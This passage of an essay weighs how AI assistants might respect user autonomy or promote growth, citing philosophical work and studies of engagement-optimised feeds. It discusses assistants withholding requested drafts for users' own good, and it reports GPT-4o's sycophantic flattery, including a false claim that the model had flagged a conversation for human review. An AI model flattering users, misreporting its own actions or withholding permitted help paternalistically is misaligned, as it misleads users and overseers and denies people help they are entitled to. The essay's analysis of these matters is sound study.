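| Adding an unrequested explanation | No, because the user can ignore it | Almost never on Dworkin's conditions; on Quong's view, when it rests on a low opinion of the user's judgement |
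| Recalling a goal the user once stated | No, if the assistant mentions it once | When the assistant keeps pressing after the user has said no |
| Withholding an answer | Yes, if the user has a claim to the answer | When the assistant does it for the user's good and the user has not agreed |
| Ending a session | Usually, even if the user can start another | When the assistant does it for the user's good and the user has not agreed; protecting someone else is a different reason |
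| Steering silently | Yes, at least if the user would reject the influence on learning of it | When the aim is the user's good, unless the user agreed beforehand to hidden steering |

An assistant can steer a user by choosing what to mention, even when everything it says is true. It does this if it brings up the user's spring goal but not their later remark that they have given up on it.

### A formal test of assistance

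*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) gives a mathematical account of the difference between helping people and imposing on them. It draws on Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach, which looks at what people are really able to do and be. A person has resources x, personal characteristics c such as skills, and social conditions s. Using the resources in a particular way, f, produces a set of activities and states b = f(x; s, c). The set Q contains every b open to the person.

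A function v gives each option b a separate score on each of the person's considered goals. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The set M contains the options in Q that no other option beats.

London and Heidari place two limits on any interaction. It must not remove every option that keeps a person above a basic minimum of capabilities, such as health and practical reason. It must also leave the person, for each option in M, an option that is at least as good on every goal. An interaction counts as assistance with the person's life plans if it respects the second limit and also offers something better than an option in M.

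Suppose the report-writer has two goals, a good report and better writing, and scores each option on them in that order. A finished draft scores (3, 0), writing from hints (2, 2) and struggling alone (1, 2). M contains the draft and the hints but not struggling alone, because hints lead to a better report and improve the writing just as much. If the assistant stops offering drafts, it breaks the second limit, because no remaining option scores 3 for the report. If it keeps both options and adds a draft with short notes at (3, 1), that counts as assistance, because the new option improves on the plain draft and the writer can still choose either of the others.

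The result depends entirely on v. The notes add nothing for someone who cares only about the report, while the assistant could remove drafts for someone who cares only about learning to write without breaking the second limit. London and Heidari distinguish v from passing preferences, which they call u, and consider it a breakdown in agency when someone makes a momentous choice based on u. A company could dismiss any inconvenient request as u. The model also holds v and c fixed. London and Heidari recognise that people acquire skills through repeated practice, but growth is a change in c and an aspiration may involve a change in v, so the model can't score either as it happens. They intend the model as a shared vocabulary for AI developers and ethicists, not as something to build into software.

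They do allow some paternalism. In their example, a friend who wants the uptown train is deep in conversation and boards the downtown one by mistake. You pull them off before the doors close. London and Heidari think this is justified because it meets four conditions:

1. You know what your friend would choose if they considered it properly.
2. They are unaware of a fact that would change their choice.
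3. You have no chance to tell them in time.
4. The burden you impose is no greater than the risk you avert.

If any condition fails, the paternalism is unjustified. London and Heidari add that helpers will often misjudge another person's values, so even well-meant interference should be rare.

An assistant in a chat will almost never meet the third condition, because it can state the missing fact in its next sentence and let the user choose. Holding back a report from a competent adult therefore fails London and Heidari's test unless the user has agreed to it. Software that acts faster than people can read is different. London and Heidari mention cars that brake automatically when the driver is distracted.

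### Asking today to be refused tomorrow

Users can agree in advance to have an assistant refuse some of their later requests. London and Heidari describe someone who knows they send regrettable messages when drunk and installs software that blocks the messages unless they can solve some maths problems. They think such systems are permissible because the person sets the restriction up, aims it at behaviour they can foresee, and limits how long it lasts and how much it covers. An instruction like "Don't write my weekly reports for me this month, even if I ask" has these features, but a general goal like "I want to write better" doesn't.

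If the user asks for a draft anyway, giving in at once makes the arrangement only a reminder, but refusing overrides someone who may have changed their mind. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. In a 1972 article, Dworkin argued that the crew may ignore him, because he wanted to guard against this very change of mind.

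That reasoning covers the report-writer who is merely tired, because they expected to be, but not one whose boss has just moved the deadline forward or whose child is ill. The user never agreed to be refused in circumstances they hadn't considered. The assistant often can't verify which situation it is in, and a tired user can make up an emergency.

A permanent agreement could leave users in the same position as Carroll and colleagues' would-be poet. It would be better to let users choose how they can cancel the restriction when they set it up. They might choose a ten-minute wait, or a requirement to type a reason, which the assistant accepts without argument. A pause like this resembles stopping someone at Mill's bridge to check that they know it is unsafe. The assistant should grant urgent requests immediately, because a user who gets a draft they didn't need misses one practice session,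 but wrongly refusing them could lose them a job.

Users who consent in advance to a restriction of this kind can easily escape it by opening a rival assistant. This makes abuse less likely, but it also means the restriction will probably help people who mostly want to keep to their plan more than people fighting a strong urge.

### Questions instead of nudges

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, argues that assistants should help people reason rather than nudge them. He starts from a dilemma. Without AI, people may find modern life too complicated to act effectively in, and so lose agency. But if they let AI frame their choices, they may lose autonomy and end up with "autocomplete for life".

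Koralus thinks nudging becomes much more dangerous when AI personalises it. Everyone in a cafeteria sees the same shelves and can complain about them together. If an assistant shows each person different prompts, he argues, they have no shared experience to discuss, and a general notice that the system "may contain nudges" would be as useless as a cookie banner. An assistant can also influence far more decisions than a cafeteria. People partly discover what they value by making decisions, so a system that frames most of those decisions may change the standards by which they judge their options, including whether to keep using it.

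Good defaults can also leave people unprepared. Koralus points out that many twentieth-century employees had guaranteed pensions and little need to plan. When pensions changed, accepting whatever the employer offered became a bad strategy, and he suggests the old schemes had probably made people less able to adapt. A user whose assistant has always chosen the structure of their reports may have the same trouble adapting to a new job.

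Koralus bases his alternative on philosophy teaching. He argues that people aim for what he calls erotetic equilibrium, a state in which a judgement would survive an appropriate range of further questions. A question can help someone get there no matter who asks it, and any resulting change of mind is still their own. A good philosophy tutor makes sure students face the central questions on a subject but doesn't try to win them over, and a student may never find out what the tutor thinks. An assistant could help in this way by asking the report-writer what their boss has to decide after reading the report.

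Questions can manipulate people too. In one of Koralus's examples, a food delivery app asks a hurried customer whether they have seen what is most popular nearby. The customer orders it for fear of missing out, although on reflection they would have chosen fish and vegetables. Koralus therefore requires that the assistant try to help the person reach a judgement that lasts, and adds requirements for privacy, security and user control. He accepts that people needn't consider every question. Someone enjoying dinner with friends has no duty to wonder whether there is a better dinner elsewhere, and a writer with an hour left can ignore most questions about prose style.

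Sunstein (2026) takes the opposite view in *Liberal AI*, arguing that AI "choice engines" could preserve autonomy and respect dignity while helping people overcome missing information and biases that harm their future selves. In reply, the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that such an engine's greatest danger is that it works. The institute also funded Koralus's research.

Koralus is right that hidden, personalised steering would be hard for users to challenge, but he gives no experiment showing that people reason better on their own after an assistant has questioned them. He also cites researchers who found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. If nudges are that weak, AI would have to make them far stronger before they could threaten independent thought. Someone also still has to decide which questions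 are appropriate. Koralus wants users to draw them from communities they choose to join, which gives the company behind the assistant less control, but most people will probably keep the default questions.

### When the assistant shapes the endorsement

Respecting autonomy seems to mean helping people in ways they would endorse on reflection, a test that also appears in Anthropic's constitution for its assistant, Claude. But an assistant that talks to someone every day can influence how they reflect. A company could have its assistant praise users whenever they practise, then ask them a year later whether they are glad it pushed them. Many would sincerely say yes, just as Carroll and colleagues' Bob sincerely wants more conspiracy theories.

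This is an old objection to Frankfurt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics argue that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's judgements about their desires as easily as the desires themselves. Checking those judgements against still higher ones only moves the problem up a level. Many philosophers therefore add conditions on how the person came to endorse the desire, for example that nothing distorted their reflection. Others require real independence from other people's control, but then someone who freely and thoughtfully joins a strict religious order would not count as autonomous.

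Influence alone can't be disqualifying, because teachers and friends also change what people value. Dworkin discusses a narrower test for nudges, under which an influence limits someone's autonomy if they would reject it once they knew about it, and it would then stop working. A company could apply this test by telling users exactly how the assistant has been encouraging them and letting them turn the encouragement off. This would detect a good deal of covert steering, but it would miss Bob's case, because he might learn how the system changed him and not mind.

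To get evidence from outside the assistant's influence, a company could compare what users say now with the goals they wrote down before they started, or ask them again after a few weeks away from the product. Neither method is decisive, because people may not have understood at the start what they would come to value, and a few weeks may not undo a year of persuasion. But if users approve of the coaching only while they are using the assistant, the company should suspect that the coaching itself produced their approval.

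The objection also applies to an assistant that simply obeys, since a year of finished drafts can change what a user wants. Researchers call it situational disempowerment when a person's beliefs, values or actions stop being accurate or authentically their own, and an assistant can contribute to this without anyone intending it. The user's abilities afterwards are therefore better evidence than their satisfaction. Someone who has learned to write and to question a draft can still ask for drafts, and can more easily notice when the assistant is talking them into something.

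## Perfectionism, or developing human abilities as a good in itself

On the autonomy account, an assistant has a reason to teach people to check a source but hardly any reason to teach them calligraphy. Perfectionists would see a reason to teach both, because they hold that developing an ability is good for people even if they don't want to, don't enjoy it and never use it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) contrasts perfectionism with the rival views that something is good for people because they desire it, or would desire it under the right conditions, and that something must be pleasant to be good for them. Gilabert, in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, quotes a version of perfectionism in which human nature determines what a good human life is, human nature involves a set of capacities, and exercising and developing those capacities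 is good for humans.

Many people favour growth without being perfectionists. They may value it because most people want it, or because capable people tend to be happier. Suppose someone spends a dull year learning to write well only because their employer insists, then retires and never writes again. On either view the year was wasted, because they got nothing they wanted and were no happier. A perfectionist thinks they still gained something. Readers who find that absurd probably value growth for its results.

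### From Aristotle to Hurka

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that just as a good flute player is one who plays well, a good human life consists in doing well what is characteristic of humans. He took this to be activity guided by reason, and called doing it well eudaimonia, often translated as "flourishing". Because eudaimonia is an activity, other people cannot give it to someone. Aristotle also noted that a person can produce something grammatical by luck or with someone else's prompting, but is a grammarian only if they do so from their own knowledge of grammar. By that standard, even many polished reports from an assistant do not make the user more of a writer.

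The best-known image of growth comes from Mill's *On Liberty*, which compares human nature to "a tree, which requires to grow and develop itself on all sides", rather than a machine built to a model. Mill thought that mental and moral powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used", and that people use them when they choose for themselves, not when they follow custom. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers. He thought exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss, because it matters what kind of people do the work as well as what work gets done. An AI assistant frees people's time rather than replacing them, so its effect on their development depends a good deal on how they use that time.

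Mill compared human nature to a tree that grows according to its own inward forces, which also counts against pushing people. He mocked those who think trees look finer clipped into pollards or cut into the shapes of animals. A company that coached a billion people towards the same brisk report style would be clipping them in a similar way. Mill may not have been a perfectionist, since he also called individuality an ingredient of happiness and may have valued it for that reason.

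Thomas Hurka developed the Aristotelian version in his book *Perfectionism* (1993). As Gilabert summarises it, Hurka sees humans as living beings with physical capacities and with theoretical and practical rationality, roughly the abilities to know things and to achieve aims. Writing a report might develop both kinds of rationality, because the writer has to understand the subject and organise many small aims under a larger one. But running a project in which an assistant writes all the reports might also develop both.

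Perfectionists who appeal to human nature need a theory of it that identifies the right capacities and explains why developing them is good, and critics doubt that any theory can do both. Other perfectionists list goods directly, such as friendship, knowledge and aesthetic experience, without appealing to human nature. They have to explain why those goods belong on the list.

Neither version requires one ideal life for everybody. People have different talents, and some goods may not be comparable, so one person may do best by writing and another by playing the cello. Perfectionists also disagree about how much growth is enough. Hurka thinks people should develop as far as they can, and an assistant that adopted this goal for its users would always have more to teach them. Perfectionists who start from a list of goods can more easily say that a successful life needs only enough of each. Some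 perfectionists give greater achievements extra weight, which could lead a company to give its best coaching to users who already write well. A more egalitarian perfectionist would value a beginner's improvement as much as an equal improvement by a skilled writer.

Kant thought that nobody can have a duty to perfect another person, and many of the goods perfectionists value require self-direction. For example, users have to practice writing themselves to become good at it. An assistant can only make that practice easier to start and more useful.

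### Raz on worthwhile options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz tried to combine perfectionism with a liberal respect for choice. He thought that being the author of one's life is a central part of living well, at least in modern conditions. Jonathan Quong, interviewed by Marshall in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, lists three things Raz thought such authorship requires: the mental abilities to understand one's choices, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

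Raz added that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of something good, because we care about it so that people can have good lives. He argued that bad options don't help with that, so nobody has a reason to provide or protect them, and removing one doesn't necessarily make a person less autonomous if enough good ones remain. He still opposed coercion except to prevent harm, including harm to oneself, because threatening or imprisoning people takes away good options along with bad ones. He accepted that governments could use milder means, such as subsidies and taxes.

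This gives a company some reason not to build features that serve no worthwhile purpose. It gives little support for refusing to write users' reports, because delegating a routine report is reasonable and may free the person for something better. Raz's requirement of an adequate range of options does support offering practice with feedback, since a user who only sees a button for finished drafts has fewer ways to work.

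Quong thinks Raz's argument cannot be both perfectionist and liberal. If coercion is wrong because it removes good options along with bad ones, Quong argues, then Raz's argument doesn't seem to exclude hypnotising people so that they never consider bad options, such as watching Michael Bay films. Hypnosis of this kind would be deeply illiberal. If Raz rules it out as manipulation, Quong replies that Raz must also rule out many subsidies, because they are manipulative too.

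Subsidies seem a weak example, because people can usually find out about them and ignore them. The hypnosis example is more worrying for AI, because an assistant can steer people without telling or threatening them.

### The case for neutrality

John Rawls argued that a free society will always contain reasonable people who disagree about how to live. Many philosophers who follow him conclude that the state should not justify its actions by appealing to a contested idea of the good life. On this view, it may build roads and protect rights, but it may not subsidise opera and neglect darts because opera is nobler. Rawls also thought self-respect requires a secure conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, and the state could weaken that conviction by favouring other plans. An assistant that kept suggesting more ambitious ways to spend the evening might weaken a user's conviction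 in the same way.

Quong thinks liberal institutions should give people a fair framework for pursuing their own plans. He argues that a state that promotes an ideal of the autonomous life resembles one that promotes Catholicism or Islam. He also regards much perfectionist policy as paternalistic.

Perfectionists reply that we can respect people without respecting every view they hold. People can change their minds, and giving them reasons to do so treats them as capable of reasoning. Defenders of neutrality answer that some beliefs are so central to a person's identity that disparaging the belief disparages the person. That is plausible for religious faith, but indifference to reports is rarely part of someone's identity.

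Another reply is that people also disagree about justice, and nobody expects the state to be neutral about that. Quong answers that reasonable people who disagree about justice still share a basic idea of fair cooperation, whereas an atheist and a devout Catholic arguing about sex before marriage may share no standard. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* argues that this answer works only if disagreements about justice are much milder than they are.

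The philosopher George Sher adds that governments shape people's preferences whatever they do, so shaping them deliberately need not reduce anyone's autonomy further. The same is true of AI assistants, but the companies that make them can still influence users openly and let them refuse.

### Does the objection reach a private company?

These arguments are about the state, which taxes people, can imprison them and claims to act for all its citizens. A company that sells an assistant does none of this. Gyms, churches and music schools promote contested ideas of the good life, and liberals rarely object. Wall (2017), in *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, points to Joseph Chan's distinction between state-centred and multi-centred perfectionism. The multi-centred version gives voluntary associations a large part in promoting the good, and an AI company could claim to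 be such an association.

Unlike people who join a gym to get fit, most people who use a general-purpose assistant for things like tax forms and recipes have not signed up for an ideal of self-improvement. Rawls concentrated on a society's basic institutions partly because they affect people's lives so deeply and from the start. An assistant that helps someone with homework as a child and job applications as an adult could have comparable effects, though the public does not elect its designers.

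The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin accepted that what other people do and urge us to do will always influence us. He wanted that influence to come from the free decisions of millions of people rather than from a political majority. When a single company sets a default for a billion users, the influence comes mostly from one decision, even though no majority imposed it. The neutrality objection therefore still applies to the company in a weaker form. It is a good reason not to steer everyone towards one ideal through hidden or hard-to-change defaults, but not a reason to avoid offering coaching openly.

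Competition between assistants should weaken the objection further. If people can choose between an assistant that drafts and one that coaches, neither company decides for everybody. This only works if the assistants differ and users can leave without losing years of saved history. But Laukkonen and colleagues cite a finding that leading models are far more alike than the human populations they serve, and many employees and pupils will have to use whatever their organisation has bought.

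Competition may not favour growth. VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, point out that current incentives reward the companies that keep the most users. They want products to ask people, after a set time, whether they would be better off doing something else, but a company that did this alone would risk losing customers. So competition reduces the chance that one company imposes growth on everyone, but it may also reduce the chance that any company offers much of it. Their proposals also show how contested an idea of flourishing can be, since they want developers to abandon most or all relational chatbots, which many of those chatbots' users would presumably oppose.

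### Machine Love

Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, asks whether machine learning could support people's growth without imposing a fixed idea of what growth is. He treats love as a practical skill rather than a feeling, and he doesn't want machines to pretend to have emotions. He borrows four principles from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm. Care is active concern for someone's growth, and responsibility is being able and ready to respond to that person. Respect means wanting them to grow in their own way, and knowledge means coming to understand them more deeply.

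Lehman tried out these ideas in a small simulated world based on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. A simulated person wanders a grid looking for squares that meet five needs: physical needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation (realising one's potential). The person always attends to the lowest unmet need, and needs gradually return after they are met. Lehman measures flourishing by the average number of needs met.

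He first added squares that were very attractive as sources of belonging but met the need slowly. The simulated person spent longer on them and flourished less. He then used a search process to redesign the world. Optimising for engagement produced many squares of this kind, while optimising for flourishing produced squares that were both attractive and satisfying.

In the remaining experiments, Lehman used an OpenAI language model, davinci-003, to apply Fromm's principles:

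- **Care.** The model read logs of what the simulated person did, such as 75 minutes of work, 280 minutes on social media and 75 minutes eating, over and over. Asked to judge as a thoughtful friend would, it consistently said that people in the world with the unsatisfying squares were not growing and that people in the other world were.
- **Responsibility and respect.** Lehman added simulated people who found real community on social media. The care system wrongly judged that they were not flourishing. A system that first asked people about their experience could tell them apart from the addicted ones.
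- **Knowledge.** The model read simulated diaries and inferred each partner's attachment style, meaning how comfortable they were with closeness. With at least four entries and 95% confidence, it made no mistakes about couples who were both secure, or about anxious people paired with avoidant ones. It usually misread an insecure person with a secure partner as secure. In the grid, an anxious person who received such inferences escaped unsatisfying relationships sooner.

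No human users took part, and the language model both played the users and judged them. The last result largely follows from Lehman's built-in rule that correct information raises a person's self-awareness. The experiment on respect is the most useful here because it shows how relying on a general theory of growth can lead to misjudging an individual. But it was an easy test, since the addicted character in Lehman's sample conversation readily admits that social media makes them feel bad. The model might well have judged a contented addict, like Carroll and colleagues' Bob, to be flourishing.

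Lehman recognises that a system built to maximise love could become paternalistic. He wants users to be able to opt out or switch to a different model, and many versions to exist for different cultures, with none becoming dominant. A system could also consult several versions, act where they agree and avoid anything that one of them rates as deeply harmful.

### Positive Alignment and the user as author

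Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argue that most alignment research tries to keep models from doing harm, and that a model can pass every test for harm without doing anyone much good. They want developers also to build systems that actively support flourishing. These systems should be pluralistic, sensitive to context, "user-authored" and polycentric (overseen by many legitimate bodies). They list perfectionism as one of four families of theories of flourishing, alongside those based on happiness, desires and objective goods, and decline to choose between them.

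Their proposal covers every stage of development. Developers would add more examples of considerate and virtuous conduct to the training data. They would train models on interactions that last much longer than a single chat, and give them memories that separate a user's long-term projects from passing impulses. A model could then resist a short-term preference that conflicts with a long-term goal the user has stated. Other organisations could supply values to add to a general model. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Groups that disagreed with a set of values could copy it and make their own version.

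Laukkonen and colleagues propose a research agenda and report no new experiments. They leave open when an assistant may resist what a user wants and who has the standing to define flourishing.

The demand that users author their own flourishing is hard to reconcile with perfectionism. If growth is good only for people who choose it as a goal, its value comes from their choice, and the proposal belongs with the preference-satisfaction or autonomy account. A perfectionist can still welcome authorship. Raz would say that there are many worthwhile lives and people should choose among them, and Mill would say that directing one's own life is itself one of the abilities worth developing. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* agrees with Mill, arguing that a life in which someone else made all the right choices might be pleasant, but that nobody can optimise flourishing from outside because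 it is an activity. Hurka's encyclopedia entry *Perfectionism* (2021) likewise notes that counting self-direction among the goods favours liberty.

Neither reason applies to a user who asks for an assistant that makes every decision for them. A perfectionist would think this a bad choice even if the user made it freely and never regretted it. Laukkonen and colleagues say people may choose a system that simply follows instructions, and their idea of authorship seems to allow this request. Their rule for how an assistant should treat its user is therefore closer to the autonomy account, whatever they believe about the good life.

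Developers still make some perfectionist decisions before any user arrives. They have to choose which examples of virtue go into the training data, and users can't make that choice afterwards. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that there is no "view from nowhere". They recommend starting from values compatible with liberty and pluralism, but acknowledge that some cultures reject even those.

### The report-writer's forty-first draft

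With an hour left, a perfectionist would probably have the assistant write the report too, since one report adds little to anyone's abilities and a rushed hour is rarely good practice. The three accounts have different implications over a longer period. Suppose the user has never mentioned wanting to write better, is content with the drafts, and can judge them well enough to stay in charge of their work. The preference-satisfaction and autonomy accounts then give the assistant no reason to do more. A perfectionist still thinks the user may be missing something, and so sees a reason for the assistant to offer a writing lesson the user didn't request.

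But a perfectionist has to consider a person's whole life, and the assistant may know little about the user beyond the reports. A user who spends the saved hours learning the cello or bringing up a child may develop more than they would by writing the reports themselves. Perfectionism therefore gives an assistant more reason to care about growth than the other two accounts do, but little help in deciding which abilities a particular person should develop.

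For a perfectionist, whether an activity benefits the user may also depend on the user's agreement. The philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that a person's life does not go better when others direct it by values the person does not endorse. On a strict reading, writing practice benefits only users who already value writing. On a looser reading, users only need to not feel alienated from the practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people with no opinion about art who visit museums because of a tax break and may benefit anyway. On the looser reading, a short note on structure might benefit an indifferent user, but withholding the draft would not benefit someone who resents the exercise.

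## What happens when systems are optimised for approval and engagement

Companies often tune their products to clicks, ratings and return visits because these are much easier to measure than preference satisfaction, autonomy or human development. Social media feeds have the longest record of this. Hardly anyone expects a feed to make its users more capable, so researchers have mostly asked the simpler question of whether people get what they themselves want from it.

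### Two selves sharing one account

Suppose a party guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this mistake mathematically. The platform in the model tries to make its users happy, but it can only observe how long they stay.

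Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, allowing for the time the impulsive self will waste. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's view as what the user really wants.

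The model needs four numbers:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls moreishness.

On average, a visit lasts 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items and is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p) to the user. In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the part after it wants to stop. If the total value is negative, the user doesn't visit.

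Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and let the platform try out more and more moreish content:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The platform sees visits get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (how strongly content tempts the user to keep going) varies, the level that maximises time spent always leaves the user with zero value.

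A nine-item visit can also be good for the user. If p stays at 0 and the content holds the reflective self's interest for longer, with q at 8/9, the visit again lasts nine items but is worth 9 to the user instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish these cases by visit length.

Moreish content may also be better content. Suppose v starts at 2 and rises by the same amount as p. The user is then best off when p is about 0.55, where a visit is worth 6.5 to them. A platform that maximises time would raise p to about 0.90, where a visit lasts more than 14 items and is worth nothing to the user.

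The model assumes that the reflective self is right. The loss would be smaller if the impulsive self's enjoyment also counted. The model also leaves out habit, since today's items don't change what the user wants tomorrow. But it does show that a company with good intentions can still fail its users if it infers what they want from their behaviour. The report-writer's forty drafts could be like the second column of the table, and counting them would not show how much the writer valued them.

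### What people say about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's algorithm showed people what they said they wanted. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and time spent on a tweet. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, using a browser extension, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

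Overall, participants preferred the algorithm's tweets, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets the algorithm chose expressed much more anger and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. So time spent roughly matched what people said they wanted for tweets in general, but was a poor guide for political tweets.

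One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing the ten tweets each participant had rated highest. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preferences can therefore favour agreement too, which matters for an assistant that learns from ratings. However, the simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with millions might find civil tweets from the other side that people would be glad to read.

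### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) estimated how much more people use social media than they would have chosen in advance. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut. They also gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits that users mostly could not override on the spot.

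The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after they stopped, people who had received them still spent 19 minutes a day less on the apps than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks, although nobody paid people to set them. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for three weeks, so at least some of them probably wanted to spend less time on the apps.

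The researchers then fitted an economic model to these results. It predicts that without self-control problems, participants would have used the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. This is more than twice the effect of the limits because, in the model, overuse today also strengthens the habit and so increases later use.

Participants varied widely around this average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. The experiment took place in 2020, early in the pandemic and before short videos became so common. Its participants were volunteers, although adjusting the sample to resemble the American population increased the estimate.

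Paying people to cut back improved an overall measure of wellbeing only slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of that came from better concentration, and there was no significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety. Allcott and colleagues also point out that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit greatly from it.

The limit tool resembles the instruction "Don't write my weekly reports for me this month, even if I ask." In the group that had the tool, 89% used it, which is some evidence that people would accept a similar restriction on an assistant. But the surveys guided participants through setting their limits, and the researchers expect that the tool alone would have had less effect.

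Allcott and colleagues say that thousands of lawsuits accuse social media companies of designing their platforms to be addictive. In March 2026, a court found Meta and Google liable for doing so deliberately in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. Engagement-driven design is therefore a legal risk as well as an ethical question. But the case concerned harm to one person, so it does not measure how much ordinary use people regret.

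### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Its training combined several reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

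OpenAI tried several candidate versions on small groups of users before the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check this concern, and it released HH because the test users had liked it.

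People complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was telling users they were geniuses. When someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

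Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI is more cautious in its published account, saying that user feedback probably amplified the problem and that several changes may have contributed. The account doesn't compare models trained with and without each change.

According to these accounts, OpenAI did not train the model to bring people back every day, but it released the version that did. A company can therefore optimise for engagement by choosing between finished models, even if it never trains them for engagement.

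The test users also liked a model that many other users soon complained about. One possible reason is that people enjoy praise in a single answer but become suspicious when every answer includes it, or when they compare screenshots and find that everyone gets similar praise. The people who complained may also have been unusual. OpenAI acted on their complaints without knowing how many others were happy with the flattery.

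Restoring the earlier version did not remove the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. In May, a user named Allan Brooks spent weeks talking to ChatGPT, which told him that the fate of the world was in his hands. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report itself, it told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do.

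Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By the time of the article, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. These cases can't show how often the assistant caused a crisis, or how often it made an existing one worse. But some of these people used ChatGPT for many hours every day, and a company that measures satisfaction by return visits would count them as very satisfied.

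### When GPT-4o was gone

In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o without warning and released GPT-5, which was less validating. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Others had lost a tool their work depended on. For *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, Naito (2025) collected 150 English and Japanese posts from 8 and 9 August and found that people often described the model as a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend.

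Within days, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. In the same post, which Futurism quotes, he said that most users can clearly separate reality from role-play but a small percentage cannot. Fortune (2026) reported in February that users protested again when OpenAI moved to retire the model for good.

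These protests challenge the view that the April complaints proved users dislike a flattering assistant. A defender of preference satisfaction can say that OpenAI took away something people valued, and that a company should not decide which sources of comfort are acceptable. A critic can answer that the model helped to create the attachment, as the recommendation system in Carroll and colleagues' example created Bob's taste for conspiracy theories. The posts do not show who is right, because they come from people upset enough to write and do not show how those people would have fared without the model.

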